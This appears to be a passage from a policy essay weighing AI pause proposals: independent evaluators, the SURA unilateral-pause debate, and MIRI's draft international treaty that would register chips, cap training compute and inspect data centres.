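METR's record so far partly supports both Amodei and his critics. In November it said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. An evaluator serving Anthropic's interests would probably not have done that. But Anthropic could redact METR's assessment of the company's progress, so it still controlled what everyone else could read.

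A law could answer part of Karpf's objection by requiring every frontier company to give evaluators access, as Amodei now proposes. If a regulator also paid the evaluators from a levy on the industry, no company could send them away or set their salaries. Evaluators might still leave to work for the companies, as bank supervisors do for banks, but a cooling-off period would help. Such evaluators would be a lasting institution. They would not slow AI development by themselves, but they could check whether companies complied with compute caps and waiting periods that someone else had imposed.

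### Do slower rules protect the leaders?

More broadly, Karpf argues that the industry should not set its own pace. He believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower one, and that it was not concerned enough to postpone its stock-market listing. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that the company already has. He would rather the government use its existing powers more aggressively, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

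A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposed it. A better test of a company's proposal is whether it could ever stop the company against its will. Anthropic's own 14-day wait fails this test because Anthropic can end the experiment. A government power to block the company's training would pass, and Amodei asked in November for the government to have that power. Karpf would presumably still object to letting Anthropic draft the rule. His argument also applies to the agency that would enforce it, since most people who know how to test frontier models work for AI companies or used to.

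A related objection is that slowing AI protects the companies that are already ahead. This is a serious problem for a release pause, which would protect the lead of whichever company had the best model when the pause began. A government could reduce this protection by blocking only models that score above the current record, so that smaller companies could keep releasing models until they caught up. The leader would then lose much of its advantage and might be less eager to propose a pause.

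Some people think it is desirable for a leading AI company to have a strong position. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that safety measures, such as monitoring training more closely or delaying a risky step, take money and time. A company can take them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. But Decker acknowledges that any company making such sacrifices would probably do so out of conviction. A company without that conviction would just use its market power to make higher profits.

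### Should a careful company stop first?

Decker was taking sides in a dispute that began in autumn 2026 over Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). According to Alexander's description, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA holds that companies worried about AI must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, that worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

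Alexander distinguishes Plan A, a global pause, from Plan C, which covers everything else. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander supports Plan A but thinks it will probably fail. Under Plan C, humanity's chances depend largely on whether the leading companies care about making AI safe. If the companies that care stop, or lose the employees who care most, those chances get worse.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks Plan C is much less cautious than it sounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes it as a plan in which the good companies build dangerous AI as fast as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful companies overtake them. He argues that in practice this is the same as an openly nationalistic plan to win the race, because both begin with acceleration.

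Plan C also includes a release pause much like the one Cowen criticises, in which a company holds back a finished model while work continues internally. This can't gain more time than the company's lead. A one-week lead, like Anthropic's over OpenAI in November, would be almost useless for safety research.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies to Alexander by describing a milder pause. A company would announce that it has stopped frontier training, or all capability research, and move the people involved to alignment and product work. It would resume if its rivals didn't follow. The company could define the pause to suit how its own teams work, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It could then strengthen the definition as others join.

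*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer to Buterin, in which his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. Alexander and Irving both want careful companies to pause together, and differ mainly over whether one of those companies should stop before the others have agreed. Irving doubts that it would be easier for a company to promise to stop if others do, because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

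Catch-up makes Irving's proposal cheaper. In the two-input model used earlier, a company that stops training and research for three months while its chips keep arriving ends up about 1.3 months late. Suppose that if rivals joined, the whole industry would be delayed by 12 months. If the company values a month of its own lead as much as a month of delay for everyone, trying the pause is worthwhile when the chance that rivals join is above

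1.3 / (12 + 1.3) ≈ 10%.

If it values its own lead five times as much, the chance has to be above 35%. Leicht's warning against halting and then resuming from a worse position applies more strongly to a company that dismisses its researchers or cancels its chip orders, because such a company would lose far more than 1.3 months.

The same catch-up makes the pause less convincing to rivals. If they know that a company can recover most of the lost time, they have less reason to believe it is making a sacrifice. They may also wait to see whether it ends the pause early. A company could strengthen the signal by letting outside auditors confirm that its chips were not being used to develop new models.

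Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences in this dispute are smaller than they first appear. He accepts that extreme forms of unilateral stopping could hurt Plan C, but he tentatively expects reasonable forms to help even then.

The uncertainty is greater between countries. The American pause that Lifland favours is meant partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. But China has already called the companies' pacing proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), so it might well see an American pause as a trick. In Alexander's earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one speaker keeps defending a pause in both countries, and the other keeps replying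 as if America would pause alone while China raced ahead. The supporter admits that China might refuse to join, or agree and then cheat in secret. A treaty would have to deal with both possibilities.

### An agreement that counts chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such a treaty in detail. They think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, and they want to prevent its creation for as long as necessary, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the inspections.

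The first step would be to count chips. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would submit a register of these chips within 120 days, listing their type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, power consumption, satellite images, intelligence services and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips or more to be fairly easy to find, but those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

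Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

The treaty would also control what the chips do:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring at declared facilities |
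| Training with up to 10^22 calculations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 calculations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only approved methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 calculations | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of older models with more than 10^23 calculations | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |
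| Research that advances towards superintelligence or would defeat the inspections | Forbidden |

The upper limit is only about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. The limit of 16 chips fits these figures, because 16 H100s running at half their capacity would need about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24.

To check how chips are used, inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computing jobs to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips. Such connections are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one efficiently with current methods. Chips that nobody could monitor adequately would have to be switched off.

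Countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means. The agreement has no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence, and governments can control misuse and the spread of the technology. Development might then continue in a single project under global monitoring.

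This is the only arrangement considered here that directly addresses both inputs to Cowen's leap, chips and methods. The Executive Council could limit annual chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and modestly expand the supply, and the research ban would hold back better methods. If both limits worked, there would be little extra progress to release when the pause ended.

But existing chips would remain and could be used for training if the agreement broke down. At the speed assumed for the 16 H100s, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could in principle perform 10^24 calculations in ten minutes. Scher and colleagues concede that a country might break out of the agreement too quickly for others to stop it. Dismantling the chips and the factories might lengthen the time needed to break out to a decade or more, but the world would also lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues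 rely instead on inspections and the threat of enforcement.

The research ban may be the weakest part. If it failed and methods kept improving threefold a year, the largest group of chips that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Interviews and whistleblowers might well expose a large secret laboratory, but they are much less likely to expose a few people with a good idea.

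Such an agreement would also entrench some companies. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the training limit. Their owners could keep selling them, and no newcomer could train a competitor. Many of the models are free to download, so there would still be some competition in running them.

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency measures. A six-month pause would be long enough to compile the chip register if governments had agreed on it beforehand, but too short to develop secure monitoring devices for the chips. They consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for developing those devices.

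### Which arrangements pass?

| Arrangement | Survives the pause | Reaches development | Binds rivals | Outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Until a president revokes it | No | No | No |
| US export controls of June 2026 | No, though the precedent may | Perhaps, through limits on foreign staff | Only companies within US reach | Partly |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Yes | Disputed | Companies that sell in the EU | Yes, through the Commission |
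| OpenAI's safety cases and reviews | As long as OpenAI keeps them | Yes, after the research stage | No | Hardly |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | As long as the company allows it | They observe it but cannot limit it | Only if a law requires it | Partly |
| Proposed international agreement | Yes, if the register and inspectors remain | Yes | Its members, with pressure on others | Large data centres yes, research doubtful |

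Several of these judgements could soon change. The Commission's investigations may settle how far European law applies to development, and an American law like the one Amodei outlined would improve most of the entries for evaluators. The entry on the agreement's survival is uncertain for a different reason, which is that the agreement is itself the pause. Its register and inspectors would be most useful once the restrictions ended and companies could start training large models again, but by then governments might see little reason to keep funding them.
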